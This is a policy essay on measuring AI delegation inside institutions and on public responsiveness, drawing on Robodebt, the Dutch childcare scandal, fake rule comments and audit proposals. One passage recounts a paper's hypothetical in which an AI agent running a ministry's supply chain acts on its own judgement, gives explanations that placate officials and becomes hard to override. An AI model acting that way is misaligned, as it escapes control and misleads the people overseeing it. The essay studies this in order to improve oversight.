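| Share of work that AI leads | Automation level for each step of a loan or claim, with a flag if AI leads every step | Well, because most cases follow the same steps |
| AI permission list | Payments, refusals and rule changes that an agent can make alone | Very well, since it resembles the approval limits set for employees |
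| Staff time | Minutes of human checking per case, separated by risk | Well, if staff time records distinguish checking from other work |
| Capital share of spending | Computing and software compared with staff costs | Partly, because outsourcing contracts often combine the two |
| Share of activity that people review | Share of cases where someone reads the original file | Only alongside the share of mistakes that reviewers miss |
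| Time to review and fix | Time from a wrong decision until the person affected gets a remedy | Well, and it would include delays after someone notices the mistake |
| Comprehension audit | Staff explain a rule, model or group of decisions without AI | Well for work that staff control, less well for a supplier's software |

A permission list is probably the best place to start. It is easy to compile, requires no estimate of productivity, and can be checked against the system's settings. For a benefits office, the list might show that an agent can approve a claim alone but cannot refuse one without a person. If the office removes that restriction, an auditor can see the change before any claim is wrongly refused.

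A comprehension audit would take more work but could reveal whether the office still understands its own system. Auditors might ask the team responsible for disability claims why the AI treats two similar illnesses differently, which past cases shaped the rule, and what would happen if the law changed. If the team can only say that the supplier handles it, the audit has found a dependence that the office's approval records wouldn't show. Banks already have procedures for validating the models they use, but Bodkin and colleagues note that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised 2026 guidance on model risk.

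There are also limits to what AI companies can teach other institutions. A ministry that buys its AI may not have access to the logs that Anthropic and OpenAI use to study their own agents. And the companies measure whether their employees control the AI, which leaves out everyone else the work affects. A ministry could do well on every measure in the table while its staff used their control to ignore applicants.

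## Can citizens, workers and customers still change what institutions do?

A ministry's staff can control their AI closely and still ignore the public, so some of the evidence has to come from outside the institution. Responsiveness is how much an institution changes its conduct because people object, vote, leave or withhold cooperation, so changes that would have happened anyway don't count. Suppose that 30% of benefits offices that received many complaints about a form rewrote it within a year, but so did 25% of similar offices that received none. The complaints probably account for only 5 of the 30 percentage points.

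### What happens after an objection

The easiest figure to find is the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. It covers only people who appealed, and they may be a small minority of those with a good case.

Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants, 100 appeal and 80 win. Of the 9,000 rightly refused applicants, 180 appeal and 18 win. Appeals have corrected only 8% of the wrongful refusals, but the system looks generous because 98 of the 280 appeals succeeded, a reversal rate of 35%. To calculate the 8%, someone has to decide a random sample of refused claims again, including those of people who never appealed.

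It also matters how long people take to reach someone who can change a decision, which may be much longer than they take to reach any human at all. barnoldlaw (2022), an Australian law blog, reproduces an adviser's account of a client with a brain injury. The benefits agency kept phoning her to demand repayment during a review that should have paused collection. Staff eventually explained that a computer started the calls and nobody could override it. They could only reduce the amount she had to repay.

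Test callers could measure how long it takes to reach someone who can change a decision. Suppose 200 callers each try to get a realistic mistake fixed. Nearly all speak to someone within an hour, but only 120 ever reach a person who can change the decision, and their median wait is nine days. That median leaves out the 80 who never reach such a person, so the office should report the share of all callers who succeed within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

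An office can also correct each mistake that people complain about without changing the rule that causes it. If it loses ten appeals over the same question on a form and pays all ten applicants, it has obeyed every ruling, but thousands of others may still be losing money over that question. A better measure than compliance with rulings is the time between the first successful appeal on a given ground and a change in the rule, and the number of people the old rule affects in the meantime.

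### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they hadn't under-reported, and demanded money if they couldn't.

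Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses the job, then claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the A$13,000 over the whole year and gets A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates a debt of 13 × A$250, or A$3,250, even though the person owes nothing.

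Warnings about Robodebt came early and from many sources. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to question officials, traced what happened to each one. This timeline follows the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law | Officials removed explicit references to averaging from the proposal that went to ministers |
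| 2014 | The department found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those calculated by hand | Officials kept developing the scheme |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond to the department | Officials stopped a briefing for the department's head |
| From early 2016 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers and later with the department's head | The head didn't engage with them |
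| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then misrepresented it |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found the method unlawful | Officials never had it finalised |
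| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that it was unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

The government stopped raising debts based only on averaging nearly five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

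The tribunal's decisions would have been a good indicator if anyone had added them up. The Canberra Times reported 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging, so the department lost the argument in 79% of these cases. But the tribunal's lower tier heard them in private and didn't publish its decisions, and the department avoided a public hearing by not appealing.

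The manager of the department's appeals branch had never read the March 2017 ruling. The New Daily (2023) reported that she told the inquiry a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per employee per year. Even if staff had no time to read them all, they could have read a random sample, or every decision that mentioned averaging.

Individual appeals helped the people who won them, but the Royal Commission concluded that they "could make no impression" on the wider failure. Two Federal Court lawsuits in 2019 had more effect. Government lawyers thought the first had good prospects of winning, and recommended seeking the advice that ended the practice. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal publish them. Researchers could then measure how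 long each ruling takes to change a rule.

An outside watchdog's approval can also mislead if the watchdog depends on the institution for information. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers used his report to defend it. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled him, and that another had misled a second department in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

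### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Under the Dutch tax authority's "all or nothing" approach to childcare benefits, a parent who received €10,000 in a year and couldn't document a €200 payment might have to return the full €10,000. When the authority suspected fraud, it also acted against whole groups of parents, knowing that some were innocent. It refused instalment plans to parents it judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence.

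Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who didn't know the rules, according to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, but the government treated the case he described as isolated and already resolved. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, more than six years after the officials' warning.

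Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021 (Dutch News, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021), but many parents were still waiting for effective compensation three years after that (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

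The reversal rate would have been a poor warning in the Netherlands. While the courts accepted the all-or-nothing approach, a parent could lose an appeal even if the penalty was far out of proportion. Someone who saw only that the authority usually won might have concluded that it made good decisions. In Australia, the rulings exposed the problem, although the department ignored them. The Dutch courts were part of the problem, so a useful monitor would also have recorded the size of each penalty relative to the mistake behind it.

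In the Dutch case, automation mainly helped choose whom to investigate. The 2020 inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, but a second inquiry, by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, examined them. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the government's risk-based checks made some groups more likely to come under suspicion and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. The committee blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, warned that the underlying patterns persist, and recommended a right to personal contact with government.

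### Software didn't make these choices

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. The Dutch authority had a risk model that learned from past cases, but it only scored applications to help select which to check. People wrote the harsh rules, set the savings targets, hid the legal advice and dismissed the warnings. At a hearing of the second Dutch inquiry, one speaker insisted that "they were not automated decisions", according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

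Automation still made Robodebt worse, because it let the department pursue far more people than staff could have investigated. The Royal Commission called removing people from the process a key factor in the harm. In 2017 the department put people back by adding a manual step before each averaged debt, but this wasn't enough to stop the scheme, which ran for more than two more years.

These cases are strong evidence that a democracy with courts, elections, a free press and an ombudsman can take around five or six years to correct an error its own staff have already spotted, though they are weak evidence about what AI does to institutions.

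### Why complaints fall

As with appeals, fewer complaints can mean that people are satisfied or that they have given up, but something may also be blocking the channel. The number of complaints an office records depends on all three:

complaints = people with a grievance × share who try to complain × share who get through

A fall in recorded complaints can have different causes. If 2,000 people have a grievance, 25% of them try to complain and 80% of those get through, the office records 400 complaints. Say it records 200 the next year. Perhaps only 1,000 people had a grievance. Perhaps 2,000 still did, but only 12.5% of them tried to complain. Or perhaps as many people tried as before, but only 40% got through because of a new chatbot.

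Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and total sensor failure among the ways an institution can lose sight of what is happening. Complaints are prone to both problems. Robodebt demands went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips several years old before they could object.

Four kinds of data would separate the explanations:

| | People are satisfied | People have given up | The channel is blocked |
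|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in a random sample of decisions | Fall | Stay the same or rise | Stay the same or rise |
| Attempts to complain, including abandoned calls and forms | Fall | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Share of test complaints that reach a person with authority | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
| What people with a known grievance say in a survey | Few have one | "It wouldn't have helped" | "I tried and couldn't" |

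The survey should start with people the office has wronged, identified from the random sample. A general satisfaction survey would include few of them and wouldn't identify those who don't know the office made a mistake. More than one explanation can also apply, since people who fail to get through often stop trying.

AI also makes complaint counts harder to interpret, because it makes complaints easier to write. If chatbots double the share of people who complain, an office could receive more complaints even as its decisions improve. The increase would be good for applicants only if the office could answer every complaint.

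### Does policy follow public opinion?

Gilens and Page made the best-known attempt to measure responsiveness across a whole government, and found that American majorities tended to lose when they disagreed with economic elites. They collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated how much adoption depended on the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

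The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. That coefficient dropped to 0.03 in a model that also included the other two groups, while the coefficient for affluent people was 0.76. Middle-income people seemed to get what they wanted mostly when affluent people wanted it too.

Critics question whether the data can separate the groups cleanly. The views of middle-income and affluent people correlated at 0.78, so the result depends heavily on the issues where they differed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 issues, and that the affluent side won 53% of those. With 185 cases the margin of error is about 7 points, so 53% can't be distinguished from an even split. But counting majorities treats 51% support the same as 90%,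 which discards much of the information in the original study.

Both methods measure agreement, which isn't the same as influence. Policy can match opinion because politicians followed voters, because they persuaded voters, or because both reacted to the same event. If AI systems increasingly shape what voters believe, agreement could rise while voters' independent influence falls.

Another approach tests whether the public reacts to policy. In the political scientist Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, people want less additional spending on something after the government has spent more on it. If opinion stopped reacting to large changes in policy, that would suggest voters no longer noticed what the government was doing and so could hardly correct it.

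These studies are also slow. With a four-year window, researchers can't finish scoring a question from 2026 until 2030. Experiments are quicker. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent randomly selected state legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received them voted more in line with their constituents. Repeating the experiment every few years would show whether legislators still change their votes when they learn what voters want, but only on the issues tested.

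### Public comments that nobody wrote

Governments often invite public comments before making a rule, and people could fake these in bulk before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, in favour of the repeal, and a single college student submitted 7.7 million against it.

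Mass letter campaigns are easy to spot when the letters are identical, but AI can word each one differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to tell them from human-written ones did no better than guessing. He then told the government and withdrew them. Kreps and Kriner later sent about 7,000 US state legislators emails written by either students or AI, and the reply rates differed by less than two percentage points.

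AI can also help real people, such as a care worker who has strong views on a staffing rule but doesn't know how to write to a regulator. A chatbot can turn her experience into an argument that officials have to answer. Rejecting every comment that looks AI-written would exclude hers along with the fake ones, so it makes more sense to check whether a real person holds the view.

An agency could contact a random sample of the people named on the comments. Suppose it receives 100,000 comments and reaches all 500 people sampled, and 150 confirm that they sent or approved the comment. The agency would estimate that about 30% of the comments are genuine, or between 26,000 and 34,000. In practice many people wouldn't reply, and the agency would have to report non-replies separately rather than assume that those comments were fake.

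Officials aren't supposed to treat public comments as votes, because a single person can raise a problem that nobody else noticed. The better measure of responsiveness is what changed between the proposed rule and the final one. A researcher could list the distinct problems that commenters raised, ask independent experts which were serious, and calculate the share of serious problems that the agency fixed. If that share fell as the number of comments grew, the volume might be causing officials to miss useful objections. If the agency used AI to summarise the comments, the researcher could also plant a few important objections and check whether they reached the officials writing the rule.

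### Who pays for the state?

Voting and complaining are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback depends partly on where governments get their money. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income tax supplied about 49% of US federal revenue, payroll taxes 35% and corporate income tax 11%. Some of the individual income tax comes from dividends and investment gains rather than work. If two-thirds of it comes from work, work supplies about 68% of federal revenue (two-thirds of 49, plus 35).

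If taxes on work supply about 70% of government revenue, a 10% fall in taxable pay would lose the government roughly 7% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later grew enough to reduce work's share to 30%, the same fall in pay would lose it roughly 3%, giving it less financial reason to keep people employed. Work's share of tax revenue measures workers' financial leverage over the government more directly than the labour share of national income does, because governments can tax pay and profits at very different rates.

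Kulveit and colleagues support this argument with the example of "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue. In their account, a government that doesn't tax its citizens gives them less reason to take part in politics, and can use that income to keep the elites and the army loyal.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But countries with oil may differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, with some data going back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, because foreign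 companies had previously kept much of the profit.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil money undermines democracy. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remains one. Oil money probably helps existing autocrats stay in power more than it turns established democracies into autocracies. That is somewhat reassuring for today's democracies, though Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their labor.

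Experiments provide better evidence on taxation itself. In a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, although most never paid. Being asked to pay tax seems to make people demand more from their government. But the study measured what citizens did, and a government might still ignore them.

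AI revenue would also differ from oil revenue because many governments own their oil, while private companies own the leading AI systems. A treasury that depended on AI profits would therefore depend on those companies. Ireland already has a mild version of this. Corporation tax made up more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2023, and ten corporate groups paid about half of that, or roughly an eighth of the total. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, but a government in that position has a strong reason to listen to its largest taxpayers. Governments could easily publish the share of revenue from their ten largest taxpayers alongside the share from work.

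### Strikes and cancellations

Workers' bargaining power depends on what their employer loses when they stop work. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike. The controllers lost despite their rare skill because the government could manage without them for long enough. By contrast, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, including a ban on requiring writers to use it.

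Counting strikes would miss this difference because a low number could mean that workers are content or that they expect to lose, as with complaints. Researchers would learn more by recording how much of its normal output an employer maintains during a strike and what workers gain from it. Suppose a strike at an insurer stops 80% of claims processing in 2026, and a strike by the same share of staff stops 20% in 2029. The workers have lost most of their leverage, even if union membership hasn't changed. Because strikes are rare, researchers could also measure how much work continues when storms, transport failures or public holidays keep staff away.

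Customers have power over a company when they can take their money elsewhere. To measure this power, researchers could compare companies that lose customers over a specific practice with similar companies that don't, and see which ones drop the practice. But leaving achieves little if every company makes the same decision. If eight out of ten banks use the same AI model to assess loans, a customer whom one of them wrongly refuses may get the same answer from the other seven. A regulator could send identical test applications to all ten banks and count how often the rest refuse an application that one has refused.

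## Who could collect the evidence?

Most of the useful evidence is inside the institutions, and anyone who wants it has to persuade them to share it, force them to share it, or infer it from outside. For example, a regulator can send test applications to ten banks without their cooperation, but only the banks know how many of their refusals a person looked at.

| Who collects | Access | Independence | Cost | Main blind spot |
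|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution, publishing voluntarily | Complete | None | Low for everyone else | Whatever it prefers to keep quiet |
| Government, through confidential reports | Any figure it has the power to demand | Good for companies, poor for its own ministries | Moderate, since someone has to check the reports | The public may see only totals |
| A statistics office, through surveys | Managers' answers | High | Low per institution | Whatever managers don't know |
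| Outside researchers, using public records | Contracts, budgets and filings | High, if AI companies don't fund them | Low to moderate | How staff handle individual cases |
| An auditor the institution hires | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who sets the scope | High per institution | Everything outside the scope |

### What companies publish voluntarily

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied how much the world's largest listed companies disclose about AI risks. They sampled the 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900, gathered 539 public documents, and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it stated even once that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

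By that low standard, 32% of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, which implies about 65% of the 900 smaller companies. Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly named familiar ones. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination and 15% mentioned misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, although experts rated it among the most severe risks.

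Acknowledging a risk is also different from reporting which decisions are delegated to software. A bank could discuss all 24 risks and not disclose how many loans its software refuses without human review, while a bank that publishes nothing may supervise its software closely. The study also leaves out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

Climate reporting is the main reason to expect better. Companies first reported emissions in whatever form they liked, then an international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that UK listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to include emissions in their annual reports. But companies don't yet have a shared definition of "a decision made by AI", as they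 do of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and someone would have to settle the definitions before compulsory reporting could work as well.

### Confidential reports and public totals

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for AI companies to report confidentially, perhaps with only industry totals made public. The reports could include AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert a company's controls, and how companies divide their computing power. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to write a common reporting standard quickly, and independent assessors to check the reports.

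An industry total can hide a company that has delegated far more decisions to AI than the others. Suppose six AI developers each make 100 high-stakes decisions a year, and the government announces that AI made 10% of them. Each of the six may have delegated ten decisions, or one may have delegated 60 and the rest none. The government could publish how many companies fall into each band, such as under 10%, 10% to 25% and above 25%, without naming any of them. With so few companies, though, even totals can reveal individual companies' figures. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

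A ministry that reported confidentially to government would be reporting to itself. An audit office, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee would be a better recipient, provided it can demand the underlying files. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman relied on officials' word instead.

### Adding questions to official surveys

Statistics offices don't sell AI, and the law in many countries forbids them to pass a company's answers to regulators, so managers have less reason to give misleading answers. These offices' surveys can also detect change quickly. In the US Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite, AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August.

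Questions about delegation would be cheap to add to a survey. If 20,000 businesses each spent 20 minutes on them, they would take about 6,700 hours of managers' time, worth $400,000 at $60 an hour. The wait for approval may matter more than the cost, because US agencies can't put the same questions to ten or more people until OMB approves them.

Confidentiality encourages honest survey answers, but it also prevents anyone who could act on them from learning which bank is in trouble. The Census Bureau's AI survey covers only businesses, so public offices would need a separate one.

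### Reading contracts and budgets from outside

*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), by researchers at Arcadia Impact, draws on a review of existing work and interviews with 14 experts, including cybersecurity staff, human rights investigators and people who use open sources to track weapons programmes.

One of the paper's two scenarios is "institutional compromise", in which an organisation under economic or political pressure gives an AI agent legitimate access to an important system, and the agent misuses or mishandles that access. In the paper's hypothetical example, a defence ministry lets an AI system run its military supply chain. The system starts rerouting supplies and buying equipment according to its own assessments, and gives explanations that satisfy the officials who ask. Six months later, staff can hardly override it without disrupting operations. Until fighting starts, the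 ministry doesn't know that its forward positions are short of supplies.

A security team would struggle to spot this because the ministry authorised the system's access, there may never be a single incident to investigate, and the victim is the organisation that runs the system. Someone has to judge whether the system still does what the ministry wants, and the best evidence for that is internal.

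Outsiders can still look for downstream effects. The paper suggests checking whether purchases are shifting to fewer suppliers, whether budgets still match the stated strategy, and whether contract changes are gradually widening what a system does. They can find much of this in procurement databases and regulatory filings, or through freedom of information requests. They can also watch for changes in language, such as an organisation switching from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven" to describe its work. The paper rates procurement records, budgets and filings as highly feasible to use but of medium value for detection.

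Suppose a benefits office first pays a supplier €2 million a year to draft letters. Over three years, three contract amendments add case summaries, then recommendations, then replies to appeals, while the budget for caseworkers falls by 40%. A researcher could learn all of this without anyone's help, and would have good reason to suspect that the office had delegated more of its work. But the researcher couldn't tell from the contracts whether officials still open the files.

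The staff cuts might also have an innocent cause, such as a fall in claims. Many of these records go back decades, so the researcher could compare the office with its own past and with similar offices that bought no AI. Even then there would be many false alarms. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 public offices have lost effective control of their decisions, and the researcher suspects 30 of those and 95 of the others. Only 24% of the 125 suspected offices would have the problem. This would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but an inspector who visited those 125 would find a real case about five times as often as one who picked offices at random.

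The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from a twelve-week project, and they haven't validated the method on real cases because none have been confirmed. They could roughly test it on older scandals. In its 2015 budget, for example, the Australian government expected to raise more than A$1 billion by recovering welfare overpayments. A researcher could test whether a search for such expected savings would have singled out Robodebt among the hundreds of other budget items.

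*Signals in the Noise* proposes an international network of monitors, independent of the leading AI developers, and says the most valuable single step would be steady funding from outside the industry. The monitors could also press for access to internal records when public records look suspicious.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those employers use to choose between job applicants. Suppliers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

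Public authorities also have to register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, where entries on policing and migration are not public. Before first using the system, authorities have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work and how people can complain. Private providers of public services have to carry out the same assessment, as do companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

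These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already used by public authorities, such as benefits offices, have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a decision, unless they profile people. A supplier might try to use this exemption for the software that summarises claims at the benefits office. Saeri and colleagues point out that the Act's disclosure duties consist mainly of notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators. These won't produce yearly figures on delegation.

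US federal agencies already have to follow rules on high-impact AI. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency has to stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval. Neither the memorandum nor the AI Act requires an office to measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

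California and New York require safety frameworks and transparency reports from the largest AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies' model reports describe individual models at release but not how much of the companies' own research is run by AI.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a US bill, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or chosen not to replace because of AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

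Such reports would be useful, but employers would have to say why each job disappeared, and they may not know or may not want to disclose it. New York State began asking in March 2025 whether automation had contributed to mass layoffs, and in the first months no employer said that it had. The bill would also miss officials who keep their jobs in the benefits office but only sign what the AI has decided.

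### Will the White House Accord's auditors examine delegation?

The heads of six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

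The accord does not require the auditors to examine delegation. Its controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

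An auditor could read that to include human review. If a company relies on staff to read transcripts that its monitors flag, testing the monitoring includes testing whether those staff notice serious problems. The wording would be much harder to apply to how much research Claude leads at Anthropic, or to whether the people who approve a model's release form their own view. Since the audits concern AI developers, they wouldn't examine whether a bank or ministry that buys a model still controls its own decisions.

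The timetable gives little reason to expect a broad audit soon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies accepted in December. They are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before the deadline for the minimum internal standards for technical controls that the auditor might check (31 January 2027). There is no date for the auditors to finish.

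Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a very narrow scope, and customers could then mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the objection is a good one. The companies could answer much of the objection by publishing the scope of each audit, including anything they asked the auditor to leave out.

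### Secrets, privacy and paperwork

Companies say that detailed reports would help their competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. The argument is reasonable for a research method but much weaker for an error rate, because a rival bank gains little from knowing that another bank's reviewers miss a fifth of planted mistakes. Publishing that figure might embarrass the bank, but it wouldn't reveal a trade secret. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with selected auditors or government officials. This protects real secrets, though everyone else then has to trust people who can't show their evidence. Publishing some figures after a year would be a fair compromise where the information quickly loses its commercial value.

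Privacy is a bigger problem in a benefits office, where an auditor who reads appeals will see diagnoses and bank statements. The auditor can read those files at the office and take away only counts. Even counts can identify someone if the report covers a rare illness in a small town, so the office should combine small groups before publishing.

The objection about monitoring staff is harder to answer. To find out whether officials read the files, an office has to record when they open each file and how long they keep it open. These records are meant to protect careful review, but a manager could use them to rank officials by speed, which would penalize those who take their time. Officials who knew they were being timed might also leave files open to look thorough.

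Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. So an office could log everything the AI does but record what its officials read only in randomly chosen weeks. It could report the results by team, agree with staff representatives not to use them for discipline, and give the individual records to an outside auditor instead of line managers. These protections would make it harder to identify an individual careless reviewer, but that isn't necessary for measuring the institution as a whole.

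Reporting also takes time, and Desai warns that audits too expensive for smaller companies will leave gaps in the market. Suppose an office makes 60,000 decisions a year, and experienced staff spend 400 hours deciding 400 of them again. Preparing 400 files with planted mistakes takes another 200 hours, reviewing them takes 100, and the logs and paperwork take 100 more. The total is 800 hours, or about half of one full-time job.

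An office that makes 600 decisions a year is far too small to justify the same work. A regulator could group ten similar small offices, give each office 40 files of each kind, and publish one result for the group. It could also exempt offices that use AI only to sort mail.

### A form for one benefits office

A short yearly form could combine the most informative measures. The entries below are invented.

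| Line | Example entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| How the office reached its decisions | 60,000 in total. No AI: 4,000. AI recommended and an official opened the file: 12,000. AI recommended and an official read only its summary: 35,000. AI alone: 9,000 | Everyone |
| What the AI can do alone | Approve claims of up to €800 a month (€500 last year). It can't refuse a claim | Everyone |
| Planted mistakes | Reviewers missed 92 of 400 (23%) | Everyone; only the auditor sees results by team |
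| Random sample of decisions | 18 of 400 were wrong, including 14 refusals | Everyone |
| Appeals | 1,100 decided and 330 successful; median of 46 days until payment; two rules changed as a result | Everyone |
| Changing the system | Only the supplier can change a rule, and the last change took 74 days | Everyone; only the auditor sees the contract |
| Working without AI | In a one-week trial, staff decided 310 cases instead of the usual 1,150 | The auditor at once, everyone after a year |

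Readers can check the lines against one another. Fourteen wrongful refusals in a sample of 400 imply about 2,100 among 60,000 decisions, so the 330 successful appeals corrected at most about a sixth of them. Readers can also compare one year with another. Here the office has raised the AI's approval limit by 60%, and they can ask whether the tests of its reviewers justified the increase.

The trial week is the most expensive item because it leaves a backlog of 840 cases. The office could instead switch the AI off for a random tenth of its cases over ten weeks. This would cover about the same number of cases but delay fewer payments at once.

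The auditor should draw the random sample, because the office being audited could pick easy cases. An audit office answerable to parliament could be the auditor for ministries, and the financial regulator could be the auditor for banks. The head of the benefits office would sign the form, but shouldn't be able to edit the auditor's figures. If the office can't fill in a line, it should write "not measured", and the auditor should publish that answer with the rest. Otherwise, an office that never looked for mistakes would seem better run than one that looked and found 18.

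## When should a reading count as a warning?

In the invented form for a benefits office, reviewers missed 23% of the planted mistakes. Readers could compare this with last year's figure, but no one has established what miss rate is acceptable. An indicator is more likely to lead to action if someone has decided in advance which reading calls for a response, who must respond and how.

Economists use a threshold rule to identify recessions. In 2019 Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government start automatic payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, suggests a similar rule for AI, under which cash, training and wage insurance would expand when disruption passes "defined thresholds", but it gives no figures for those thresholds.

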